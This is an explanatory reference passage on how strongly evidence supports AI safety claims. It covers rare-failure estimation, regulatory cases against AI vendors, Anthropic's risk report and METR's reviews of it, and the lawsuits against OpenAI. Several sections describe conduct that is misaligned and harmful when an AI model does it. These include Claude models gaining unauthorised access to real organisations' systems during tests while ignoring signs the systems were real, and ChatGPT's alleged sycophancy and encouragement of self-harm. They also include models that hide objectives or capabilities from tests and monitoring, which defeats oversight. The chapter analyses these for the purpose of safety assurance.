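Airliners' safety record fits these strict targets, but engineers don't rely on tests alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers also study the design and construction for reasons to believe the system has no serious faults. If they are 95 per cent confident of this before testing, a clean run of n hours makes another 10n clean hours likely. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody yet understands AI systems well enough to have such confidence, so they recommend surrounding AI systems with simpler safeguards that engineers do understand.

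### Estimating rare failures

If a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 times, 2,000 test replies will contain no harmful ones 98 per cent of the time, but a million replies to customers will contain about ten. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at the scale on which people use these models. Even OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations can't measure failures much rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

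Researchers are looking for ways to measure such rates with less testing. As *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) puts it, "zero is not a rate". One approach is to make a less safe version of the model, which fails often enough for failures to be counted. Researchers then use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique. They sample replies from the less safe version and give each harmful reply a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. Acceptable replies count as zero, and the average over all the replies estimates the original model's failure rate.

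*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its internal activity. This requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that define it. The method also depends on an AI judge and fixed sets of prompts. It can help estimate how often a prompt in those sets gets a rare harmful reply, but it can't find dangerous prompts outside them.

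### Attackers

All these calculations assume that future cases resemble the ones in the test, but attackers deliberately choose cases that don't. Suppose only one in ten million possible prompts gets a harmful reply. A random test of any practical size would probably miss these prompts, but an attacker who found one could use it every time. If the attacker shared the prompt, the failure rate across all customers would rise with no change to the model.

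Developers can learn more by testing with attackers who adapt, but an adaptive attacker's messages are not independent. In Kaur's framework, an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has therefore run one trial. Another trial means starting again with a different attacker or a fresh automated search. If the developer counts all 100 messages as trials, its clean result will look far stronger than it is.

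### Hidden objectives

A developer might claim that its model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues while appearing to do what the developer wants. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that behavioural tests can't establish this, however well testers design them. A model that hides its objective during testing will have results that look the same as those of a model with no hidden objective.

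Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB-53. They conclude that governments increasingly want evidence of properties that outside testers can't verify with the access they have. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, so their survey is less reliable than their logical argument. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for other claims, such as limits on bias or evidence that a model has a capability.

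Their argument is an example of the red-teaming problem above. If models with and without hidden objectives are equally certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, and repeating the test won't change that. But concealment may be imperfect. Suppose a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 1 per cent of tests, and a model without one would always pass. After 300 independent clean tests, the odds of a hidden objective would fall by a factor of about 20.

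But the tests may not be independent, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will pass every test it recognises. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden objective, and that half of all models with one would conceal it perfectly. Clean tests can rule out only the other half, so no number of them can bring the chance of a hidden objective below about 5.3 per cent.

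Behavioural evidence can therefore change how likely a hidden objective seems, but it can't verify that there is none unless the developer has some other reason to rule out successful concealment. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formal proof of a compatible conclusion, that behavioural tests are informative but can only narrow the possibilities to a group of models that behave alike under the test conditions. The value of the tests then depends mainly on how likely successful concealment is, and that possibility is harder to dismiss because current models can recognise tests.

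Seth and Sankarapu also consider the objection that regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept probabilities instead of proof. They reply that engineers understand fairly well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which they operate. Frontier AI models do not yet have comparable limits.

They propose adding three kinds of evidence from inside the model. A probe would test for signs of the property in the model's internal activity. Activation patching would change parts of that activity to find which parts cause the behaviour. A comparison of the model before and after safety training would show whether the training produced the mechanism. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If those rates held for a new model, a clean probe result would cut the odds that a response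 was deceptive by a factor of roughly 20 to 100.

That is a big assumption, because a new model might deceive in a way that the probe has not learned to detect. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this research is not yet mature enough to verify such claims by itself. They take most seriously the objection that their proposal might replace one weak form of assurance with another. They would revise their view if, among other things, testers began routinely catching hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone.

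### "Never"

Suppose the firm claims that its chatbot never tells users how to harm themselves. One harmful reply refutes the claim if staff can reproduce it and confirm that the grader was right. But staff can't prove the claim by collecting clean replies, however many they collect, because the next reply could still be harmful.

Researchers can sometimes refute the claim that a model never gives a harmful reply without waiting for one to occur by chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the probability of a particular reply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches first among the continuations that seem most likely to turn harmful. The method gives a proven minimum for the chance of a harmful reply to a given prompt, even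 when that chance is extremely small.

One failure disproves the claim that failures never happen, but it gives much less information about how often they happen. In 520 replies, the firm should expect about five failures if the true rate is 1 per cent and between two and three if it is 0.5 per cent. Seeing exactly one favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven.

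## Where have safety claims gone further than their evidence?

Some companies advertise their products in absolute terms. IntelliVision, a US software company, said its face recognition software had zero gender or racial bias, and LexisNexis advertised legal research with "100% hallucination-free" linked citations. Customers can rarely check such claims because the seller holds the test data, but in a few cases a regulator or an outside researcher has compared them with the evidence.

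Four of the cases below ended in settlements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought three of them, and the Texas attorney general brought the fourth. Companies that settle with the FTC normally neither admit nor deny the allegations, and the company in the Texas case denied breaking the law. The accounts of these cases therefore rest mostly on allegations that no court has tested. The FTC can act if a seller lacked adequate evidence for an advertised figure when it made the claim, without having to prove the figure false.

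### An AI detector and the text it learned from

Workado sells an AI Content Detector, which estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed over 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and GPT-4. Workado also said it had developed the detector with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries.

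The FTC alleged in April 2025 that the detector's underlying model could classify only academic writing effectively, because its developers had trained or fine-tuned it only for that purpose. According to a summary of the complaint by the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025), the training material consisted of academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. In independent testing, the detector correctly classified 53 per cent of general-purpose content.

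A detector that is right 53 per cent of the time on both human and AI writing is close to guessing. If a teacher thinks a pupil and a chatbot are equally likely to have written an essay, a flag from the detector should raise the teacher's estimate that the chatbot wrote it only from 50 to 53 per cent.

Even if the 98 per cent figure had been true for academic text, it would not have supported the advertisement. If a quarter of a customer's documents were academic and the rest general, overall accuracy would be about 64 per cent. Workado generalised from one population to another, much as hospitals did when they relied on Epic's own accuracy figures for its sepsis model. A coverage audit could have exposed the problem by listing the kinds of text customers submit and showing that there were no test results for blog posts or news articles.

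Workado settled, and the FTC says the final order stops the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products without "competent and reliable evidence" that they are as accurate as claimed. Workado could advertise 98 per cent accuracy again if it had such evidence.

### Face recognition with "zero" bias

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claims that its face-recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and that it was free of gender and racial bias. The FTC also alleged that the company falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and that it lacked adequate support for its claim that nobody could fool its anti-spoofing technology with a photograph or video.

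Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the training images showed about 100,000 people, and that the company increased the number of images by adding altered versions of the same pictures. It also says that results from NIST, which runs public tests of face recognition, undermined the company's claims.

"Zero bias" would have been hard to support even with good data. Suppose a firm runs 3,000 comparisons on women and 3,000 on men and sees no errors in either group. By the rule of three, the error rate in each group could still be as high as 0.1 per cent. The true rates might be 0.1 per cent for women and 0.01 per cent for men, a tenfold difference that the test would probably have missed. The firm could report that it found no difference and state how large a difference its test could have detected, but it could not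 claim zero bias.

The claim about millions of faces counts variations as separate examples, as does a test set of 520 prompts written from 52 templates. A brighter or rotated copy of someone's photograph may help a system cope with lighting and angle, but it adds little information about how the system handles other people. Only a test can provide evidence of accuracy, however large the training set really is.

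IntelliVision accepted an order that forbids it from misrepresenting the accuracy of its software or how well the software works for people of different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

### A weapons scanner at two settings

Evolv Technologies makes the Express, a walk-through scanner. Government Technology reported that more than 800 schools in 40 states had installed Evolv's scanners by the time the FTC acted in November 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system*, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items such as laptops and water bottles, work more accurately than metal detectors and cut staffing costs by 70 per cent.

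The FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about both finding weapons and ignoring harmless belongings. A single miss disproves the claim that its scanners detect "all weapons", and in 2022 one missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing at a school.

Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that school officials then made Evolv's scanner more sensitive and that the false positive rate rose to 50 per cent. If that means half of the pupils without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 pupils would have about 500 false alarms each morning. On a day when one pupil brought a knife and the scanner caught it, about one alarm in 500 would be correct. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to find more knives, but told customers that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that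 schools might need more staff.

The Express might ignore laptops at a low sensitivity and find most knives at a high one, but Evolv's advertising claimed both benefits together. To support that claim, the company would have needed to report the share of weapons detected and the share of harmless items flagged, both measured at the same setting and in the same kind of building.

Another problem was that the scanners used metal as a proxy for weapons. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the complaint as calling the difference between "weapons detection" and metal detection "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal. They can therefore miss a ceramic blade and flag a laptop.

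Evolv replied that the case concerned its past marketing language and that the FTC had not challenged the basic effectiveness of its technology. That reply is compatible with the allegations, because a scanner can be useful and still do less than its maker advertised. Under the settlement, Evolv must stop making unsupported claims about detecting weapons, and some schools can cancel contracts they signed between April 2022 and June 2023.

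### One hallucination in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts clinical notes and summaries from patients' records. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 per cent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number.

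Texas settled with Pieces in September 2024. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes the state's view that the company's hallucination rate was "likely inaccurate" and that advertising it "may have violated" the state's law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any violation in the settlement itself (Troutman Pepper, 2024). It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately, and it complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement (Legal Newsline).

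The state did not publish a competing rate, so an outsider can't tell which side was right about the number. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000, someone would have had to check about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and find no severe hallucinations. Pieces had enough summaries to do this, since it had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million. At the advertised rate, those would contain up to 54 severe hallucinations. Finding them would take a lot of work, because an invented allergy looks the same as a real one until someone checks the patient's record.

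The rate also depends on what counts as "severe". A wrong drug dose might count only if it reached the patient, only if a doctor failed to correct it, or in every case. Each definition gives a different rate for the same software, just as revising a hazard list changes a coverage figure. A busy clinician who reads "less than 1 in 100,000" will probably take it as the chance that the summary on the screen contains a serious error.

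According to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*, the settlement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly how it defines any such metric in its advertising or to have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also help hospital staff understand how far they can rely on the product. The agreement lasts five years unless the state ends it early.

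### Real citations and wrong answers

In 2023, several companies began selling legal research tools that search a database of cases and have a language model answer from the results. Lawyers had already gotten in trouble for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, so the sellers stressed that their tools were different. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Thomson Reuters said its approach avoided hallucinations.

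In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested the products on more than 200 legal questions they had written, using a method fixed in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if it cited a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's tool hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw tool on about a third. Both did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, which hallucinated on 43 per cent.

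LexisNexis replied that its promise applied to the linked citations, meaning that a link leads to a real document. That may be true, but a real case can still be cited for something the judge never said, or after a higher court has overturned it. A lawyer would naturally read "hallucination-free" as describing the answer, when it described only whether the source existed.

Thomson Reuters said that its own tests had found about 90 per cent accuracy on the questions its customers ask. Its objection is partly fair, because the Stanford set included deliberately hard questions, some based on a false premise. The one-third figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Westlaw misled ordinary customers in 2024. But the company's figure came from internal testing that outsiders could not examine, and 90 per cent accuracy would still leave one answer in ten wrong or incomplete. Both figures describe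 products that have since changed, so neither is a guide to the current versions.

### A conclusion that may be right

Developers of large models make claims that are much harder to check than the accuracy of a scanner. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from the models it had by 15 July. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

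Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) outlines its argument in its contents list. It claims that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (dangerous abilities that they hide) and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. It also claims that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop it in most of the scenarios considered.

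METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, examined this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but left out of the public one also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

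A conclusion that risk is low can hold even when the argument for it is weak, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, is capable of causing one, and gets past the safeguards. Suppose also that nobody knows whether the model is misaligned, so we put that chance at 50 per cent, and that the safeguards never work. If the chance that the model is capable enough is 1 per cent, the overall risk is still only 0.5 per cent. If a stronger model raises that chance to 50 per cent, the risk rises to 25 per cent, even though nobody has learned anything new about alignment or safeguards. A low rating that depends on limited capability may therefore not hold for the next model.

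Even the capability step relies partly on tests, so a model that hid its abilities would look less capable than it is. Anthropic lists this possibility among its report's limitations, and adds that capabilities may change suddenly with scale and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

The claim that unnoticed severe misalignment is "very unlikely" has a further weakness, which is that two of the four arguments Anthropic gives for it rest on much the same assumption. Anthropic's own wording for each argument is milder, either "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on combining them. If each argument cut the odds of misalignment threefold and all four were independent, together they would cut the odds 81-fold. But experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones are both reassuring only if Anthropic would have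 noticed misalignment. If a model could hide its misalignment from the tests, both arguments would fail.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say its comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic's willingness to let such criticism appear is some evidence of good faith. But readers can't tell from published reviews alone whether a company with a veto has ever used it.

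METR has raised similar doubts about another part of Anthropic's reporting, on the risk that models will automate research and development. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had much more access when it reviewed the August report, including to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Both judgements can be correct, because an early warning should come before the danger, but a reader who saw only the word "low" would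 miss the second.

### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic also had to correct a count. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet.

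The company had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, to save time, an AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Reading the 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed this incident, because the scan did not cover the transcript it was in.

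Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. The company could have estimated the search's sensitivity better by planting artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search caught.

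In a letter to Congress, Anthropic also called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for this letter. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

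The misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they carried on when there were signs that the systems were real. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted those signs and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The letter's wording might still be defensible on a narrow reading, since recklessness differs from having a harmful goal. But members of Congress could easily have taken it to mean the models had done nothing wrong.

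### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failed to disclose risks it knew about.

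The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say it reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, the authorities or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarized the central charge: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice" (quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

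Florida's attorney general had already sued in June, alleging that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while concealing risks to children and other users, according to the State AG Report. The complaint also alleges that Altman personally directed the product's safety policies. That month, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of states was investigating the company, which said it was cooperating. The FTC had opened an inquiry in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. Such an order does not accuse a company of breaking the law.

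OpenAI replied to the eight states that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on it.

These usage figures are weak evidence about the alleged harms, which might involve few people. If 990 of 1,000 teenagers used ChatGPT for ten minutes a day and the other ten used it for eight hours, the average would be 14.7 minutes. Offering parental controls is a first step, but it doesn't show how many families switch them on or whether they prevent harm. A comparison of similar teenagers with and without the controls would be much better evidence.

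The states could use a transcript in which ChatGPT encourages suicide to refute a promise that it never does, but not to show how often this happens or whether ChatGPT caused what the user did next. OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 supports their allegation of excessive agreeableness for that version, but they would need separate evidence for later versions.

Much will depend on what OpenAI told consumers. Its system cards contain many caveats, but few consumers read them, and the test in consumer-protection law is generally the impression that advertising gives a reasonable person. So a careful technical document might do little to protect a company whose advertising made a broader claim.

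Some of the states also want the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless someone can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. If "demonstrate" meant "prove with behavioural tests", no developer could comply, because a model with hidden objectives may pass every test.

### The errors compared

| Case | Status | Claim | Error of inference |
|---|---|---|---|
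| Workado | FTC settlement | 98% accuracy on all types of AI text | Applying a result for academic text to everything else |
| IntelliVision | FTC settlement | Zero bias, and training on millions of faces | Claiming zero without evidence, and counting altered copies as new people |
| Evolv | FTC settlement | Detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Combining the benefits of two settings, and treating metal as a measure of weapons |
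| Pieces | Texas settlement, violation denied | Under 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | Giving a rate without making clear what it counted |
| Legal research tools | Independent test | Hallucination-free linked citations | Letting the existence of a source stand for a correct answer |
| Anthropic's risk rating | Outside review, which agreed that risk was low | Catastrophic risk from misalignment is low | Relying on methods that might not have detected a higher risk |
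| Anthropic's incident count | Corrected by Anthropic | Three incidents | Searching an incomplete set of transcripts |
| OpenAI | Suits filed, allegations only | ChatGPT is safe, according to the states | Alleged: giving a general assurance despite known risks |

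## How should the strength of a safety claim be worded?

Some companies in the cases above had evidence for only part of what they advertised. LexisNexis, which advertised "hallucination-free" citations, is one example. Medicine, climate science, intelligence analysis and advertising law all have rules for matching words to evidence, and AI developers can borrow from each.

### Rules in other fields

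Many medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, lists five factors that determine the rating: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistency between them, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Indirectness means that the studies concern somewhat different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question. Many AI benchmarks would be rated lower for indirectness because their prompts differ from what users write. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, reviewers should rate each important outcome separately, so the evidence on a drug's benefits can be rated higher than the evidence on its side effects.

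*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives standard sentences for each rating of certainty. If a treatment has a large effect, reviewers write that it "results in" a large reduction when certainty is high, "probably results in" one when it is moderate and "may result in" one when it is low. In one review, people were nearly twice as likely to have cataract surgery when they didn't have to pay for it, but the certainty of the evidence was low. Under these rules, the reviewers should write that waiving the fee "may" increase the number of operations.

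The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates the quality of the evidence and the probability of an outcome on separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines confidence as a judgement, from very low to very high, that reflects the evidence and how far it agrees. It defines likelihood as a probability, where "likely" means at least 66 per cent and "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. IPCC authors should give a numerical range instead of a word when they have enough information, and they must provide a "traceable account" of the evidence and reasoning behind each key finding.

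The IPCC kept this approach for its Sixth Assessment Report. *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied it inconsistently in the Fifth and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The basic distinction between likelihood and confidence is still useful for AI, because a developer can estimate a very low failure rate from very weak evidence.

US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203. It sets out seven bands of probability, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 per cent). Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University reports that sentences containing both had confused senior readers. Analysts must also separate information from assumptions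 and, where appropriate, say what would change their judgement.

Advertisers have a stronger motive to exaggerate than reviewers do, and the FTC regulates when they may make a claim as well as how they word it. An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before publishing it. How much evidence the advertiser needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim. Evidence that arrives later may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but it doesn't excuse the advertiser for lacking evidence when the claim was published.

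The rule also covers what an advertisement implies. *Dietary Supplements*, an older FTC guide for supplement sellers, tells them to consider the "net impression" of the whole advertisement, including the product's name and the pictures. By the same reasoning, a company that calls its guardrail "validated" should already have the evidence a reasonable buyer would think the word implies.

### How readers understand probability words

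People vary widely in how they interpret words such as "likely" and "rare". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found that people took "rare" to mean a risk of 10 per cent on average, and "very likely" to mean 84 per cent, with wide variation. If the chatbot firm describes harmful replies as "rare" when their true rate is 0.1 per cent, and its customers read the word as people do in health, many will imagine a rate about a hundred times too high. The word also wouldn't help them distinguish the firm's chatbot from a competitor's with a failure rate of 10 per cent.

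Official definitions of "likely" also differ. A comparison in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* shows that a 62 per cent chance is "likely" under the US intelligence standard and on NATO's scale, but is too low to count as "likely" on the scales of the IPCC and the European Food Safety Authority.

Adding numbers to words such as "likely" helps, but only if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the official table of ranges, a third could hover over the word to see its range, and a fourth saw the range in brackets after the word, as in "likely (55–80%)". On average, participants' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 66 per cent with brackets and 32 per cent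 with words alone. The table and the hover text made little difference. In an earlier experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, participants opened a linked table only one time in eight.

This scoring penalised readers whose range was narrower than the official one. A reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 75 per cent, entirely within the official range, scored only 60 per cent. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) rescored the answers without that penalty. Agreement rose to 82 per cent with brackets, 60 per cent with the table or hover text and 51 per cent with words alone. Brackets still did much better than the alternatives, so a developer should put the number in the sentence and not in a glossary. The number can also be more precise than the word's default range. A proposal published by the IPCC (2016) would let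 authors write "likely (65%–75%)" when the data support it.

Two phrases can convey roughly the same probability and still leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments. In one, 481 people in the UK took "unlikely" to mean a 24 per cent chance on average, and "a small possibility" to mean 19 per cent. But 48 per cent thought that a scientist who called an outcome "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22 per cent for "a small possibility". In another experiment, a numerical range also suggested more agreement among scientists than "unlikely" did.

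Official probability terms are too coarse to be useful for most AI failure rates. The IPCC's lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 per cent, and ODNI's scale goes no lower than 1 per cent. A failure rate of 466 in a million and a rate of one in a billion would get the same IPCC label, though the first is 466,000 times as high. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, recommend precise numbers for communicating uncertainty clearly. They also point out that a speaker might prefer words because they can protect the speaker's credibility when a prediction turns out wrong.

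### A proposed wording scheme

The following scheme is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on readers. For each question that evidence might answer, it gives a sentence template and lists which words the evidence supports and which it does not. The examples use invented figures for the chatbot firm.

| Question | Form of sentence | Permits | Does not permit |
|---|---|---|---|
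| What do the tests include? | "We have tests for these 17 hazards and none for these three." | "covers", "includes tests for" | "handles", "protects against", "safe" |
| Have known failures returned? | "None of these 40 known failures recurred in 30 runs each." | "no regression found in these cases" | "fixed", "no regressions", "resists attacks", "safe" |
| How often did failures occur? | "We found harmful content in 12 of 10,000 replies sampled from last month's conversations." | "observed", and "estimated" if the sample is representative | "never", "zero", "validated", "safe" |
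| Does the test predict behaviour in use? | "For five of our last six updates, the test predicted the later rate of harmful replies to within a factor of two." | "validated for predicting this rate" | "validated" alone, "proven", "safe" |
| Does the safeguard reduce harm? | "In a randomised trial, the filter reduced harmful replies from 30 to 18 per 100,000." | "reduced", with the amount and setting | "prevents", "eliminates", "safe" |

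"No regressions" sounds like a claim about the whole product, whereas "no regression found in these cases" limits the claim to the cases the firm tested. Medical reviewers have a similar problem. Santesso and colleagues asked 110 people, mostly specialists in reviewing evidence, to judge possible wordings, and many objected to saying that a treatment "does not" have an effect when the result was only close to zero. The researchers nevertheless kept "does not" as an option.

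"Observed" describes the sample, and "estimated" extends the result to a larger population. A firm that wrote its own test prompts can report the failure rate it observed on them, but it can't call that figure an estimate of the rate its customers would see.

"Validated" needs a stated use because, as Cronbach and Meehl argued, researchers validate an inference from a test and not the test itself.

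A firm can say a safeguard "reduced" something only if it compared results with and without the safeguard, and it should say what it counted. If each half of the trial in the table had 500,000 replies, the filter cut harmful replies by 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 22 to 54 per cent. That is good evidence that the filter reduced harmful replies, but not of how many people it kept from being hurt.

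A test result alone cannot justify calling a product safe, because that also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable. A firm could instead write, "Our safety committee judged this risk acceptable for adult customers," and give the committee's threshold and reasons. Readers could then accept the test result but disagree with the committee's decision.

Good evidence for one claim in the table doesn't establish the others or make them unnecessary. A successful trial of the filter in English doesn't show whether it works on Polish messages if the firm never tested any. The overall failure rate could stay at 0.12 per cent even if an old and very serious failure came back in one conversation in a million. A test can also accurately predict a rate of harmful replies that is far too high.

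### Details that belong with every claim

Each claim should come with nine details. For the firm's observed failure rate, they might be:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Chatbot 4.2, with the system prompt of 3 November 2026 |
| Property | Gives instructions for self-harm or encourages it |
| Population | Replies to customers writing in English, November 2026 |
| Attacker | None; ordinary customers only |
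| Rate and interval | 12 in 10,000 replies (95 per cent interval: 6 to 21) |
| Grader | An AI model; staff confirmed all 12 flags and read 1,000 unflagged replies, finding no failures |
| Tester's independence | The firm's own staff, with no outside review |
| Known gaps | Other languages; messages with images |
| Expiry | 1 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model, system prompt or filter |

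In the entry for the grader, the interval of 6 to 21 accounts only for sampling error, not for failures that the grader missed. Staff found no failures in 1,000 of the replies that the grader passed, but by the rule of three, the failure rate among passed replies could still be as high as 0.3 per cent. The grader could therefore have missed up to about 30 failures in the sample of 10,000, more than twice as many as it found. The firm should either state next to the figure that the interval covers only sampling error or have staff read many more replies.

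If the entry for the attacker is "none", a buyer who worries about deliberate misuse can see that the figure doesn't address it. For a test with attackers, the entry should give their skill, their access to the model and the number of tries they had.

The idea of an expiry date comes from proposals for auditing AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and users change their behaviour. They propose that each audit finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A firm that builds on another company's model may struggle to follow this rule, since the provider might update the model without notice. The firm could ask in its contract to be told of updates, or rerun a small regression test every day and treat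 the claim as lapsed if the results change without explanation.

### Three sentences from a system card, rewritten

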